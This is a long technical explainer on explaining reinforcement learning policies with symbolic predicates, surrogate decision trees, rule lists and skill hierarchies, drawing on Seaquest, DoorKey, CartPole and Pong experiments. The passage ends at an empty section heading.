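# Explaining reinforcement learning policies with symbols, surrogate models and layers

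## What does it mean to explain a learned policy in layers?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment so as to collect as much reward as possible. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes that rule, and inspecting the network's many numerical weights does not reveal why the agent chooses an action. Explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to explain these choices. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers in the field.

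A layered explanation describes a policy's broad decisions with symbols that people already understand, such as objects, subgoals and if-then rules, and uses models fitted to data for the rest. Suppose an agent steering a submarine in a video game moves up. A layered explanation would be that the agent is heading for the surface because its oxygen is low, and that it went straight up rather than up and left because a small model (or a network nobody has explained) scored that move highest. The first part is readable, but it may not be true of the agent or help anyone.

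### States, actions and return

At every time step the agent is in a state, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and arrives in a new state. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of agents that decide at several levels, define it in a form equivalent to

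$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of 20, 0 and 20 on the next three steps make a return of 20 + 0 + 0.81 × 20 = 36.2.

A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows $\pi$ from then on:

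$$q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\right]$$

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that learns to estimate Q-values. An agent with good estimates can simply take the action with the highest Q-value. Q-values only partly explain that choice, because they show how much better the action is than the others but not why.

### Two example games

In Seaquest, an Atari game, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers. The Farama Foundation's documentation page, *Seaquest*, gives the rules for a version that researchers use. The agent has 18 actions. It can move in eight directions, with or without shooting, shoot without moving, or do nothing. It sees each frame as an image of 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 100,000 numbers. An enemy is worth 20 points at the start. Divers earn points when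 the submarine surfaces with six aboard, and each is worth 50 points the first time. Oxygen runs down at a constant rate, and the submarine blows up if it does not surface in time. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) adds that the player loses a diver when surfacing with one to five aboard and a life when surfacing with none.

This scoring encourages an agent to shoot. *Graying the black box* (2016), an early attempt to look inside DQN agents, attributed the game's difficulty to this, because a hit is rewarded at once and a rescue only after the sixth diver. At a discount factor of 0.99, the 300 points for six divers are worth about 15 if they arrive 300 steps later, which is less than the reward for shooting one shark now. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) describes an agent with a related flaw. When the researchers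 generated screens that maximised the Q-value of each action, screens with low oxygen appeared for every action, although going up was the only sensible move when oxygen was low. Test games confirmed that this agent died mainly from suffocation, not collisions.

DoorKey is a smaller environment in which a wall divides a grid into two rooms, and the agent has to fetch a key, unlock the door and reach a green square. Farama Foundation's *Door Key* lists seven actions, two of them unused. Failure earns 0, and success earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), so an agent that uses half the allowed steps gets 0.55 when it reaches the square and nothing before. Random actions rarely lead to the square. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that the door-opening action has an effect in only one state, where the agent has the key and stands facing the door.

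A written plan fits DoorKey much better than Seaquest, because DoorKey's subgoals come in a fixed order, while Seaquest's compete and keep coming back.

### Surrogates, predicates and skills

A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to imitate a policy. For Seaquest it might be a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a joystick move. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) describe the fitting as ordinary classification in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (an earlier survey with the same title as Saulières's). The state is the input, and the original policy's action is the label to predict. They also warn that the resulting explanation is of the approximation, not the original policy.

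Trees that imitate a complicated policy tend to be large. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports about 1,800 internal nodes per agent for trees 15 questions deep. Each decision requires answering at most 15 questions, but nobody could hold the whole tree in mind. This is a good practical reason to use symbols and levels.

A predicate is a named statement about a state that is true or false. *Approximate Shielding* makes "low-oxygen" true when the oxygen reading is below 16 and "very-low-oxygen" true when it is below 4. It then permits surfacing only with six divers, with at least one diver and low oxygen, or with very low oxygen. This rule is easy to read, but a designer chose the threshold of 16 rather than deriving it from an agent's network. If an agent actually turned upwards at 30, an explanation that used this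 predicate would be somewhat false.

A symbolic abstraction uses objects, relations, predicates or subgoals in place of raw numbers. JAXAtari's *Seaquest Environment* documents a reimplementation of the game that replaces the pixels with a list of objects. The list has room for 12 sharks, 12 enemy submarines and four divers, with their positions and sizes, and is accompanied by the number of divers aboard and an oxygen level from 0 to 255. DoorKey can be described more coarsely with two predicates, "has the key" and "the door is open". Since the door cannot open without the key, these yield three abstract states (groups of states that an explanation treats as one): no key yet, key in hand, and door open. This description can explain why the agent is heading for the key, but not why it turns left, because it leaves out the agent's position and heading.

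Actions can also be grouped over time. A skill, which much of the literature calls an "option", is a learned sub-policy that pursues one subgoal for several steps. Klissarov and colleagues define it as a triple $\langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle$. The start condition $\mathcal{I}$ marks the states in which the skill may begin, the sub-policy $\pi$ picks actions while it runs, and the stopping condition $\beta$ gives the probability that the skill ends in a given state. In DoorKey, the skill "open the door" may begin in any state where the agent holds the key and the door is shut. Its sub-policy turns and moves the agent until it faces the door, then opens the door. Its $\beta$ is 0 while the door is shut and 1 once it is open. A single action also fits the definition, as a skill that lasts one step (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

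A high-level policy chooses which skill runs. In the scheme known as call-and-return it waits until the skill stops and then chooses again, and its reward for one choice is the discounted sum of whatever came in meanwhile:

$$R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{\tau-1} R_{t+\tau}$$

Here $t$ is the step at which the skill starts and $\tau$ is the number of steps it lasts. Hundreds of small moves may reduce to a handful of choices, which makes learning easier and gives a reader far less to follow. Other agents choose a skill again at every step. In NEXUS, which Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) present in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, short rules make this choice among neural skills. For such an agent, "it is surfacing" describes only the current step, because the agent may switch skills at the next one.

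None of this makes a skill readable by itself, since a skill can be labelled only by a number, such as 3 of 8. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that not every hierarchical method produces behaviour that people can interpret, and Emunds and colleagues add that skills an agent discovers on its own often overlap, or collapse until the agent uses only one. One remedy is to set each skill's goal by hand. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich (2000) had the programmer define each subtask by a predicate that ends it and a local reward. A subtask can then ignore irrelevant information. For example, an agent on its way to the key need not know where the green square is. The drawback is that a badly chosen hierarchy can rule out the best policy. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a ready-made door-opening skill that fails on a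 stuck door, when an agent free to push and jiggle the door might have got through.

### Layers and modules, old agents and new ones

Layering and modularity often come together, as in skills under a high-level policy, but they are different things. A layered explanation puts broad decisions above detailed ones, such as "surface" above "up" in the game Seaquest. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) describes an agent in a Minecraft setting whose task of stacking blocks breaks down into finding a block, getting it and putting it in place. A modular explanation sets parts side by side, such as one small tree for Seaquest states near the surface and another for deep water. Both trees output joystick moves and neither is broader than the other, so explaining a move requires the boundary between the two regions and whichever tree applies. Klissarov and colleagues use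 "modularity" for a related property, that one can reuse a part without caring how it works inside.

A more important distinction is between post-hoc explanation, which describes a finished policy without changing it, and built-in interpretability, which comes from designing or training the agent in a readable form. Lipton drew a similar one in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), between transparency (how the model works) and post-hoc explanation (what else we can learn from it), but conceded that the distinction is not absolute. Saulières uses "explanation" for both, and admits that this stretches the word.

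If a firm already has a trained network steering its robots, building a new agent with readable rules doesn't explain that network. NEXUS is such a new agent. Its rules choose its skills, or at least narrow the choice, so there is little doubt that they are faithful at that level, but they don't explain any other agent. A surrogate tree does describe the original network, though it may do so incorrectly, and if it takes over control of the robots, it becomes a new agent too.

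Puiutta and Veith found in 2020 that most methods imitated and simplified a complex model. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and about 35 that fit a readable surrogate, but the two surveys' categories differ too much to show a trend. Twenty of the 54 are hierarchical agents, of which 12 focus on interpretability. The other eight belong to a line of work that originally aimed to improve performance on tasks that divide into parts, so a hierarchy may not have been designed to explain the policy.

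### Three scores that can disagree

Fidelity is the share of states in which the surrogate $\hat\pi$ picks the same action as the policy $\pi$. On a set $D$ of states kept out of the fitting, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* computes it as

$$\text{Fidelity}(\hat\pi, \pi) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat\pi(x) = \pi(x)\right]$$

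The percentage means little unless we know where $D$ came from. Return is a different score, the reward the surrogate collects when it plays the game itself. Simulatability is how easily a person can work through the model by hand and predict its output; *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) requires that a person can reasonably inspect the entire model at once. Testing this directly requires human subjects, so researchers often use stand-ins. Emunds and colleagues count rules and condition checks per decision, and *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) also uses measures that don't need human subjects.

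A made-up case shows that a surrogate can score well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose we sample 1,000 Seaquest states from a good agent's games, and in 20 of them oxygen is low and the agent goes up. Surrogate A has one rule, "chase and shoot the nearest enemy", and matches the agent in the other 980. Its fidelity is 98 per cent and it is easy for a person to simulate, but it never surfaces, so it runs out of oxygen on its first tank. Surrogate B has a second rule for surfacing, but it disagrees with the agent in 200 states because it patrols empty water from left to right where the agent goes from right to left. Its fidelity is 80 per cent and its return is about the same as the agent's. A tree with 1,800 nodes might beat both on fidelity and match the agent's return, but it would be too large for anyone to follow.

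Fidelity and performance also disagree for real agents. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) fitted surrogates to agents for two other Atari games. In MsPacman, a logistic regression (a classifier built on weighted sums) had a fidelity of 82.9 per cent but performed poorly, while in RoadRunner, a decision tree with a fidelity of only 54.7 per cent performed very well. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree closely matched an agent that balances a pole on a cart when the two were compared on stored states. When the tree controlled the cart itself, it switched the force back and forth at high frequency, whereas the original policy had pushed smoothly.

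A surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still explain little. *ReShap* (2026) leaves out one surrogate for two games because the agent's recorded play contained fewer than two distinct actions. A surrogate that always gave that one action would score 100 per cent on such recordings. *ReShap* also asked people four questions about a decision tree, with inputs such as "Feature 12 = 15111.683". Someone can trace a tree like that to the right answer without knowing what the agent is doing. Predicates and subgoals are meant to make that clear.

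Four designs combine readable parts with learned ones. Milani and colleagues list two of them, trees with a linear model at each leaf, which give each region of the state space its own simple model, and methods that group states into abstract states. Saulières describes agents in which a planner arranges symbolic actions and a learned sub-policy carries out each one. Emunds and colleagues use rules to choose the skills.

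| Design | Usual kind | What is symbolic | What is learned | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple model per region | Post-hoc | The boundaries between regions, if they use readable features | The small models, and often the boundaries | Why the original network acts as it does; what a region without a name stands for |
| A graph of abstract states | Post-hoc | The nodes, if predicates describe them | The grouping of states and how often one node follows another | Differences between states inside one node |
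| A symbolic plan over skills | Built-in | The subgoals and their order | The sub-policy of each skill | How a skill carries out its step |
| Rules that choose skills | Built-in | The conditions for each skill | The skills; in some variants also the choice among skills that the rules allow | Single actions inside a skill; in those variants also the final choice of skill |

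## How is a policy copied into a readable model, and what limits the copy?

A surrogate tree (the student) can look accurate on recorded games of the original policy (the teacher) but fail when it plays by itself. One wrong action takes it into a state the teacher never visits, where it has no examples to follow, so it errs again and drifts further. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows this in LunarLander, a simulated landing task in which the teacher scored 221. Rule lists fitted once to the teacher's own states agreed with the teacher more often as they became more detailed, but nearly every landing still failed, with average returns between −467 and −240.

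### VIPER

An earlier algorithm called DAgger deals with this by letting the student play and then looking up what the teacher would have done in the states the student reached. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built on it to make VIPER, which produces decision trees and still serves as a baseline in 2026. It works in rounds:

1. The teacher plays some games, and VIPER stores every state together with the teacher's action.
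2. VIPER draws a sample from the store, favouring states where a wrong action would cost a lot.
3. CART, a standard algorithm for growing decision trees, fits a tree to the sample.
4. The tree plays. VIPER labels the states it reaches with the teacher's action and adds them to the store.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat (Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds for Pong), and VIPER keeps the tree that does best in a final comparison.

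Steps 3 and 4 come from DAgger and already help a great deal. In LunarLander, they raised the score of Garrido-Merchán's best rule list to 155, still below the teacher's 221.

VIPER's own contribution is the sampling in step 2. It gives each state the weight

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the return the teacher expects from state $s$ and the second term is the Q-value of the worst action there. Suppose the teacher has two actions, with Q-values of 10 and 9.9. The weight is 0.1, because the wrong choice loses next to nothing. With Q-values of 10 and 0 the weight is 10. VIPER is therefore 100 times as likely to draw the second state, and the tree will use its questions to get that one right.

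The weight depends only on the worst action. If a state has three actions worth 10, 9.9 and 0, its weight is 10, even though confusing the first two would do little harm, so the tree may use questions to separate them. Many teachers have no Q-values, so Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability that the teacher gives each action. A state then counts for more if the teacher gives some action a probability near zero, which is a reasonable sign that the action is bad but doesn't measure how bad it is.

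Like the Seaquest surrogates, the copies in a small example from Bastani and colleagues rank differently on fidelity and return. An agent starts in the middle of a row of states. The largest reward is just below the second-to-last state on the left, a slightly smaller one is at the far right, and the far left gives no reward. The best policy is to go left and turn down one state before the end. With nine states on either side of the start and rewards of 30 and just over 29, a copy that always goes left makes the teacher's choice in nine of its ten decisions but misses the turn and gets a return of 0. A copy that always goes right gets over 29, although it makes the teacher's choice only once in ten decisions. Fidelity therefore ranks the worse copy higher, while a loss measured in Q-values ranks the two correctly. Bastani and colleagues prove that a student trained on such a loss loses little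 return as long as it does well in the critical states. The proof requires a convex loss, which decision trees don't have, so the evidence for VIPER itself is experimental.

The 2018 experiments were on small problems. In Atari Pong, the teacher was a DQN that received pixels, while the tree received a few numbers extracted from the image, such as the position and velocity of the ball. Both scored a perfect 21. VIPER needed 769 nodes to reach that score but only 127 to reach 20, while DAgger without the weighting needed 7,967 to reach 21. On cart-pole, the pole-balancing task, a tree of three nodes (one question and two answers) reached the maximum score of 200. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree of 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

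Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that software could check for safety, and a solver can handle 769 nodes. They also extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. The tree played perfectly in tests, but the solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. Adding one question at the top of the tree fixed this. The original network did not have this fault, though it may have had others that nobody could check for. Anyone reading the tree as an account of the network would therefore have wrongly attributed the fault to the network.

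### How many rules does a close copy need?

Trees grow so large partly because each question in an ordinary tree compares only one measurement with a threshold, for example "is the pole leaning to the right?" A network can weigh several measurements together. It might push the cart right whenever the pole's lean plus half its turning speed is above zero. On a chart of lean against turning speed, the line between "push left" and "push right" is then slanted. Rules that test one measurement at a time can only draw boundaries parallel to the axes (they are "axis-aligned"), so they have to approximate the slanted line with a staircase.

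Garrido-Merchán works out how good the staircase can get and how many steps it takes. Cut each of the $d$ measurements into $B$ bins, so that the possible states fall into $B^d$ boxes, and let the rules choose one action for each box. A box that lies wholly on one side of the teacher's boundary causes no errors. Only the boxes that the boundary passes through do, and these become smaller as $B$ grows. If $\epsilon_B$ is the share of the teacher's states in which the best possible rule list disagrees with it, then

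$$\epsilon_B \le \frac{C\,\rho_{\max}\,P}{B}$$

$P$ is the size of the boundary within the region the teacher visits (a length in two dimensions, an area in three), $\rho_{\max}$ is the highest density of visits in that region, and $C$ is a constant that depends on $d$ and on how the visits are spread. Under mild conditions on the boundary, axis-aligned rules can therefore copy a policy as closely as desired. This result applies to the best possible list, which an algorithm that adds one rule at a time may not find.

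The price depends heavily on the number of measurements. A slanted boundary passes through a number of boxes on the order of $B^{d-1}$, and Garrido-Merchán proves that for such a boundary the error cannot shrink faster than $1/B$ either. With ten bins per measurement:

| Measurements ($d$) | All boxes ($10^d$) | Boxes on a slanted boundary (order of $10^{d-1}$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
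| 6 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

These figures leave out constants, which depend on the slope of the boundary and on $d$, so the growth from row to row is more informative than any single entry. Halving the error requires doubling $B$, which multiplies the last column by 2 with two measurements, by 8 with four and by 32 with six.

Garrido-Merchán states the result as a number of rules but derives it by counting boxes, and one rule can cover many boxes. The lists in the experiments were far shorter than the formula would give. With 12 bins per measurement, they had about 120 clauses on CartPole, which has four measurements, compared with 1,728 from the formula. On Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing itself up, there are six measurements, and the lists had about 85 clauses compared with 248,832. The formula is best taken as a warning about bad cases. LunarLander, with eight measurements,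 comes closest to a bad case, because about 300 clauses matched the teacher in only 78 per cent of states.

Even 85 clauses are a lot to read, and shorter lists lose return. On CartPole, with two bins per measurement, Garrido-Merchán's method produced nine clauses that amount to "push towards the side the pole is tipping". They agreed with the teacher in about 90 per cent of states but scored only about 210 against its 489.8, because small errors add up over a long balancing act. A list of about 34 clauses scored 473.3. (VIPER's version of the task stopped at 200 points, so the nine clauses might well have looked close to perfect there.)

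One way around the problem is to allow formulas that combine measurements. For a stricter version of cart-pole, in which the pole has to settle upright, Bastani and colleagues extracted another three-node tree, with a weighted sum of the measurements at each leaf. A second way is to divide the policy among several small trees, known as a mixture of trees. A third is to name the combination. If a designer defined the predicate "the pole is about to fall to the right" to mean that lean plus half the turning speed is above zero, a single question would replace the staircase. The number of rules needed therefore depends on the terms the rules can use.

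### Copying into clauses about objects

Garrido-Merchán's student models are written in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of logical rules called clauses. The clauses are first-order, which means they can contain variables that stand for objects, directions or actions. For example, the single clause "if A is the next move on a path to the key, do A" can replace separate rules for walking up, down, left and right to the key.

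The method first collects states and labels each with the action the teacher most prefers. If there are too many states to list, it uses DAgger's loop. It then builds the program one clause at a time. Each candidate clause consists of an action and up to three conditions from a fixed vocabulary. Its score is the share of the remaining states it covers, weighted by how often the teacher visits them, multiplied by how often its action matches the teacher's in those states. A clause that covers 30 per cent of the states and matches the teacher in 90 per cent of those scores 0.27, which beats the 0.10 of a clause that covers 10 per cent and always matches. The method adds the best clause to the list, sets aside the states it covers and looks for the next. It ends the list with a default action for any states left over. When the program runs, the first clause whose conditions hold decides the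 action.

Garrido-Merchán trained 15 teachers on DoorKey with a grid of 8 by 8 cells and copied each into clauses. In plain words, the program from the first teacher is:

1. If there is an open path to the goal, follow it.
2. If you are facing the key, pick it up.
3. If you are facing the door and carrying the key, use the door.
4. If you are facing the door, use the door.
5. Otherwise, move towards the key.
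6. Otherwise, move towards the door.
7. If the cell ahead is blocked, turn right.
8. Otherwise, use the door action.

A reader can follow these clauses and find faults in them. Clause 3 is redundant because clause 4 gives the same action in more cases. Clause 4 also makes an agent without the key try the locked door before looking for the key. These faults would be very hard to spot in the teacher's 12,038 parameters.

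The more important test was whether the copies still worked on grids of other sizes. Garrido-Merchán compared the clause list with four decision trees. Two trees, one grown by CART and one by VIPER, used the same relational features as the clauses, such as the direction to the key. The other two used coordinates, such as the agent's column. The table gives the return on each grid, averaged over the middle half of the 15 runs, and the median size of each copy.

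| Policy | Size | 6×6 | 8×8 (fitted here) | 16×16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher network | 12,038 parameters | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
| Clause list | 9 clauses | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 |
| CART tree, relations | 17 leaves | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| VIPER tree, relations | 14 leaves | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| CART tree, coordinates | 359 leaves | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |
| VIPER tree, coordinates | 387 leaves | 0 | 0.505 | 0 |

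The coordinate trees failed completely on the new grids, because a question like "is the agent in column 5 or beyond?" describes a different situation when the room changes size. They were also more than twenty times as large as the other trees, since they had to list positions where the others could name a relation. The teacher worked on all three sizes, so the coordinate trees also misrepresented what it had learned. Garrido-Merchán points out that trees and clauses did equally well when they had the same relational vocabulary, so the transfer was due to the vocabulary, not Prolog.

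In that vocabulary, the predicate for "the next move on a path to the key" runs a hand-written search for the shortest path that avoids walls and the locked door. This search provides much of the clause list's ability to adapt to a new grid. The experiment doesn't show whether the neural network does anything like a path search inside. The clause list plays DoorKey well, but it agreed with the teacher in 90.7 per cent of states held back from the fitting, against about 98.7 per cent for the relational trees. "It is moving towards the key" is probably a fair general description of the teacher, but the exact route comes from the predicate.

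A CartPole observation contains no objects, only four numbers, so a clause can only be a set of thresholds. CART and VIPER, which both produce trees, beat the clause list in all 15 runs, by 78.5 and 76.2 points on average. These averages cover six settings of $B$, including the coarse lists that scored about 210, so they overstate the gap at the finer settings, where the best list came within about ten points of the teacher. The VIPER baseline also differed from the original. Because its teacher had no Q-values, Garrido-Merchán weighted each state by the gap between the teacher's two highest action scores. Despite these caveats, the trees have a real advantage, and moving the list's thresholds to where a tree would have put them did not close the gap. Garrido-Merchán attributes this to the list's format. A tree can test a condition once and build many branches on the result, while every clause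 has to restate its conditions.

On Acrobot, the clause list also scored below the trees in every run, by about 15 points. Garrido-Merchán counts this as a match, which seems generous because the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

### NUDGE and SCoBots

VIPER and the Prolog method do not change the teacher. Two related methods use the same components to build new agents. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of them, NUDGE, in which a neural agent guides the search for logic rules and reinforcement learning then sets each rule's weight.

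Guidance is necessary because the number of possible rules explodes with the number of objects and relations. NUDGE starts from very general rules, such as "jump if there is an enemy", and makes each more specific by adding one condition, for example that the enemy is close by. It scores each new rule $R$ by how well it agrees with the neural agent:

$$\text{score}(R) = \frac{1}{N(R)} \sum_{s} \pi_\theta(s)^\top \pi_R(s)$$

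Here $\pi_\theta(s)$ lists the probabilities the neural agent gives each action in state $s$, and $\pi_R(s)$ lists the probabilities given by an agent whose only rule is $R$. If the neural agent jumps with probability 0.9 and goes right with probability 0.1, and the rule gives 0.8 and 0.2, that state contributes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The divisor $N(R)$ measures how often the rule's conditions hold, so a vague rule doesn't score higher just because it applies everywhere. NUDGE keeps the few highest-scoring rules, refines them again and repeats the process.

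It then gives the surviving rules random weights and trains these by reinforcement learning. A condition such as "close by" is true to a degree between 0 and 1 rather than being simply true or false, so training can adjust the whole rule set in small steps. Delfosse and colleagues show one rule for a game in which the agent has to fetch a key and reach a door: go right if you don't have the key and the key is to your right. NUDGE's rules choose single moves and NEXUS's choose skills, which affects how many rules each needs.

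Because a NUDGE agent's final training aims at reward, its rules explain its own behavior and not that of the neural agent that guided the search. The weights on the rules are also part of the explanation, because two agents with the same rules can perform very differently. In Loot, a game of keys and chests, NUDGE scored 5.66. When Delfosse and colleagues kept the rules but set every weight to 1, the score fell to 0.51, about the same as random play.

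Named conditions make an agent easy to alter. In another game, the agent is a fish that eats smaller fish and dodges bigger ones. Delfosse and colleagues changed the game so that colour decided which fish were safe, replaced "is bigger" with "has the same colour" in the rules and got a score of 3.26 without retraining. A neural agent scored −0.37, though it had no comparable chance to adapt. They also report beating a DQN on one Atari game and scoring similarly on another, but an expert supplied the candidate rules for those games, so these results are weak evidence of how well the search works.

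*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. A concept bottleneck is a layer of named quantities that all information has to pass through before the model produces an output. SCoBots have two in a row. The first turns the screen into a list of objects with properties such as class, position and size. The second uses functions that people chose beforehand to turn the objects into relations, such as the distance between the ball and the paddle or the speed of the ball. A small neural network learns to pick actions from these relations. The network is then copied into a decision tree, as in VIPER, but here the tree replaces the network as the agent.

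On nine Atari games, SCoBots scored about as well as ordinary deep agents or better. In Pong, the computer opponent follows the ball, so its paddle's position is nearly as informative as the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues found that deep agents had learned to rely on the paddle's position. When they hid the opponent's paddle but left it active, a high-scoring agent could no longer catch the ball, even though a map of which pixels mattered to that agent had looked sensible. In a SCoBot, the distance to the opponent's paddle is a named input, so an expert can see that the tree uses it and remove it. The agent then has to learn to use the ball's position instead.

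### Where predicates come from, and what happens when they fail

People wrote most of the predicates in these experiments by hand. The predicates therefore have clear meanings, but the rules can express only what the designer thought of. Garrido-Merchán names this as a limitation of the Prolog method, which can combine predicates but cannot add new ones. Delfosse and colleagues likewise say that NUDGE can approximate a neural policy only if its predicates and objects are expressive enough.

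Object detectors supply part of the vocabulary automatically, such as the ball and the paddles, but a person still chooses which relations to compute, such as distance and speed. Most published work avoids the difficulty of detection. For example, Delfosse and colleagues took the objects for the SCoBots experiments from OCAtari, a library that provides the true objects in each frame.

Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, tried SCoBots with a detector that learns without labelled examples. It draws boxes around things on the screen, sorts them into classes by similarity and tracks them from frame to frame. In Boxing, an agent whose final policy was a set of rules scored 91.2 with true objects and 51.8 with detected ones. In Pong, the best result hardly changed, from 15.0 with true objects to 14.4 with detected ones.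 But rules on detected objects scored zero or below in the other three Pong set-ups, and each figure averages only five games.

The errors also seem to compound. In the same Boxing set-up, turning the neural policy into rules lowered the score by less than 2 points with true objects (from 93.0 to 91.2) but by about 13 with detected ones (from 65.0 to 51.8).

A learner could also fill the gaps in a hand-written vocabulary by inventing predicates, the remedy Garrido-Merchán points to. But an invented predicate comes without a meaning. Someone has to look at the states in which it is true and name it, and the name may not fit. Delfosse and colleagues criticise earlier rule learners because a policy full of unnamed predicates is hard to interpret, and they list discovering predicates automatically as future work for NUDGE.

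The newest idea is to have a language model propose the vocabulary. Garrido-Merchán suggests this but tested only whether Claude could repair existing rules for a key-and-door task, using existing predicates. All four of Claude's repairs improved the programs. This is encouraging for rule-writing, but it doesn't show whether a language model can name the distinctions that a particular network makes.

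If a predicate is missing, the best outcome is a longer explanation. The coordinate trees for DoorKey could not express "towards the key" and needed over 350 leaves, which made the problem obvious. A worse outcome is possible when another predicate can stand in for the missing one. Suppose someone copies the Pong agent that follows its opponent's paddle, using a vocabulary that includes the ball but not the opponent. Because the ball and the opponent's paddle move together, a tree that follows the ball could reach high fidelity. The explanation would be short, plausible and false, and ordinary games would not expose the error. Removing the opponent's paddle from the vocabulary is a good repair when building a new SCoBot, because the new agent then has to use the ball, but in an explanation of an existing network it would hide the network's reliance on the paddle.

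When a predicate is misdetected, the rules are unchanged but are applied to false facts. In Skiing, the detector that Grandien and colleagues tested often labelled trees as the player. They did not train an agent for that game, but a rule such as "turn left if a tree is close to the player" would have fired because two trees were close together. Missed objects cause a subtler problem. Grandien and colleagues describe a system that fills in zeros for them, so a zero can mean either a real measurement or an undetected object, and a rule with a threshold treats both alike.

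A detection error does less harm to the explanation when the agent itself uses the detector. If a SCoBot mistakes a tree for the player, it acts on that mistake, so "it turned because a tree was close to the player" correctly describes the agent's reason, even though it is false about the game. VIPER's Pong teacher worked from pixels, and only the decision tree used the extracted numbers. If one of those numbers had been wrong, the explanation read from the decision tree would have been false about the game and unrelated to the teacher's decision.

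## Can a policy be split into parts that are each simple to explain?

A decision tree has to approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase of thresholds, which is one reason trees that closely copy a policy grow so large. Dividing the states among several small trees can remove the need for the staircase, provided the line between the trees can slant. *MoËT* (Mixture of Expert Trees; Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach. It keeps VIPER's loop, in which the teacher labels the states the student reaches while playing, but fits a mixture of trees instead of a single tree.

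### A gate and several small trees

Each small tree is called an expert. A gate, which is a set of weighted sums of the measurements, determines how much each expert counts in a given state:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_{i=1}^{E} g_i(s)\,P_i(a \mid s), \qquad g_i(s) = \frac{\exp(\theta_i^\top s)}{\sum_{j=1}^{E} \exp(\theta_j^\top s)}$$

$E$ is the number of experts, $P_i(a \mid s)$ is the probability expert $i$ assigns to action $a$ in state $s$, and $\theta_i$ holds the gate's weights for that expert. Suppose the gate gives two trees shares of 0.7 and 0.3 in some state, and the trees assign "left" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The mixture's probability of "left" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

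Networks usually learn by many small adjustments, but a tree's questions can't change by small amounts, so Vasic and colleagues train the trees and the gate in turn:

1. The gate starts with random weights.
2. For every stored state, the method works out each expert's responsibility, which is the expert's share of the probability that the mixture gives to the teacher's action.
3. It grows each tree again on all the states, with each state counting in proportion to that tree's responsibility for it.
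4. It moves the gate's weights one step towards the responsibilities, and goes back to step 2.

If the gate gives two trees equal weight for a state, and one tree gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1, their responsibilities are 0.9 and 0.1. In the next round, the better tree is fitted mostly to states like this one, and the gate sends more of them to that tree. Small accidental differences at the start therefore grow into a split of the states between the trees, but the procedure has no step that favours a split a person would recognise.

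A blend of several trees is difficult to state as a rule, so Vasic and colleagues also use a hard version, in which only the expert with the largest share acts. All the shares have the same denominator, and the exponential function preserves order, so the largest share belongs to the expert with the largest weighted sum $\theta_i^\top s$. Every decision then reduces to checking that one expert's sum is larger than the others and that certain thresholds in its tree hold. Solvers handle these comparisons much better than exponentials.

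Vasic and colleagues used a solver to check that their CartPole policies keep the pole close to upright. All the policies passed. The check took about 6 to 12 seconds for policies with two experts and up to 336 seconds for those with eight. It covers ten of the game's 200 steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics, as Bastani and colleagues had done for VIPER.

### The diagonal and the staircase

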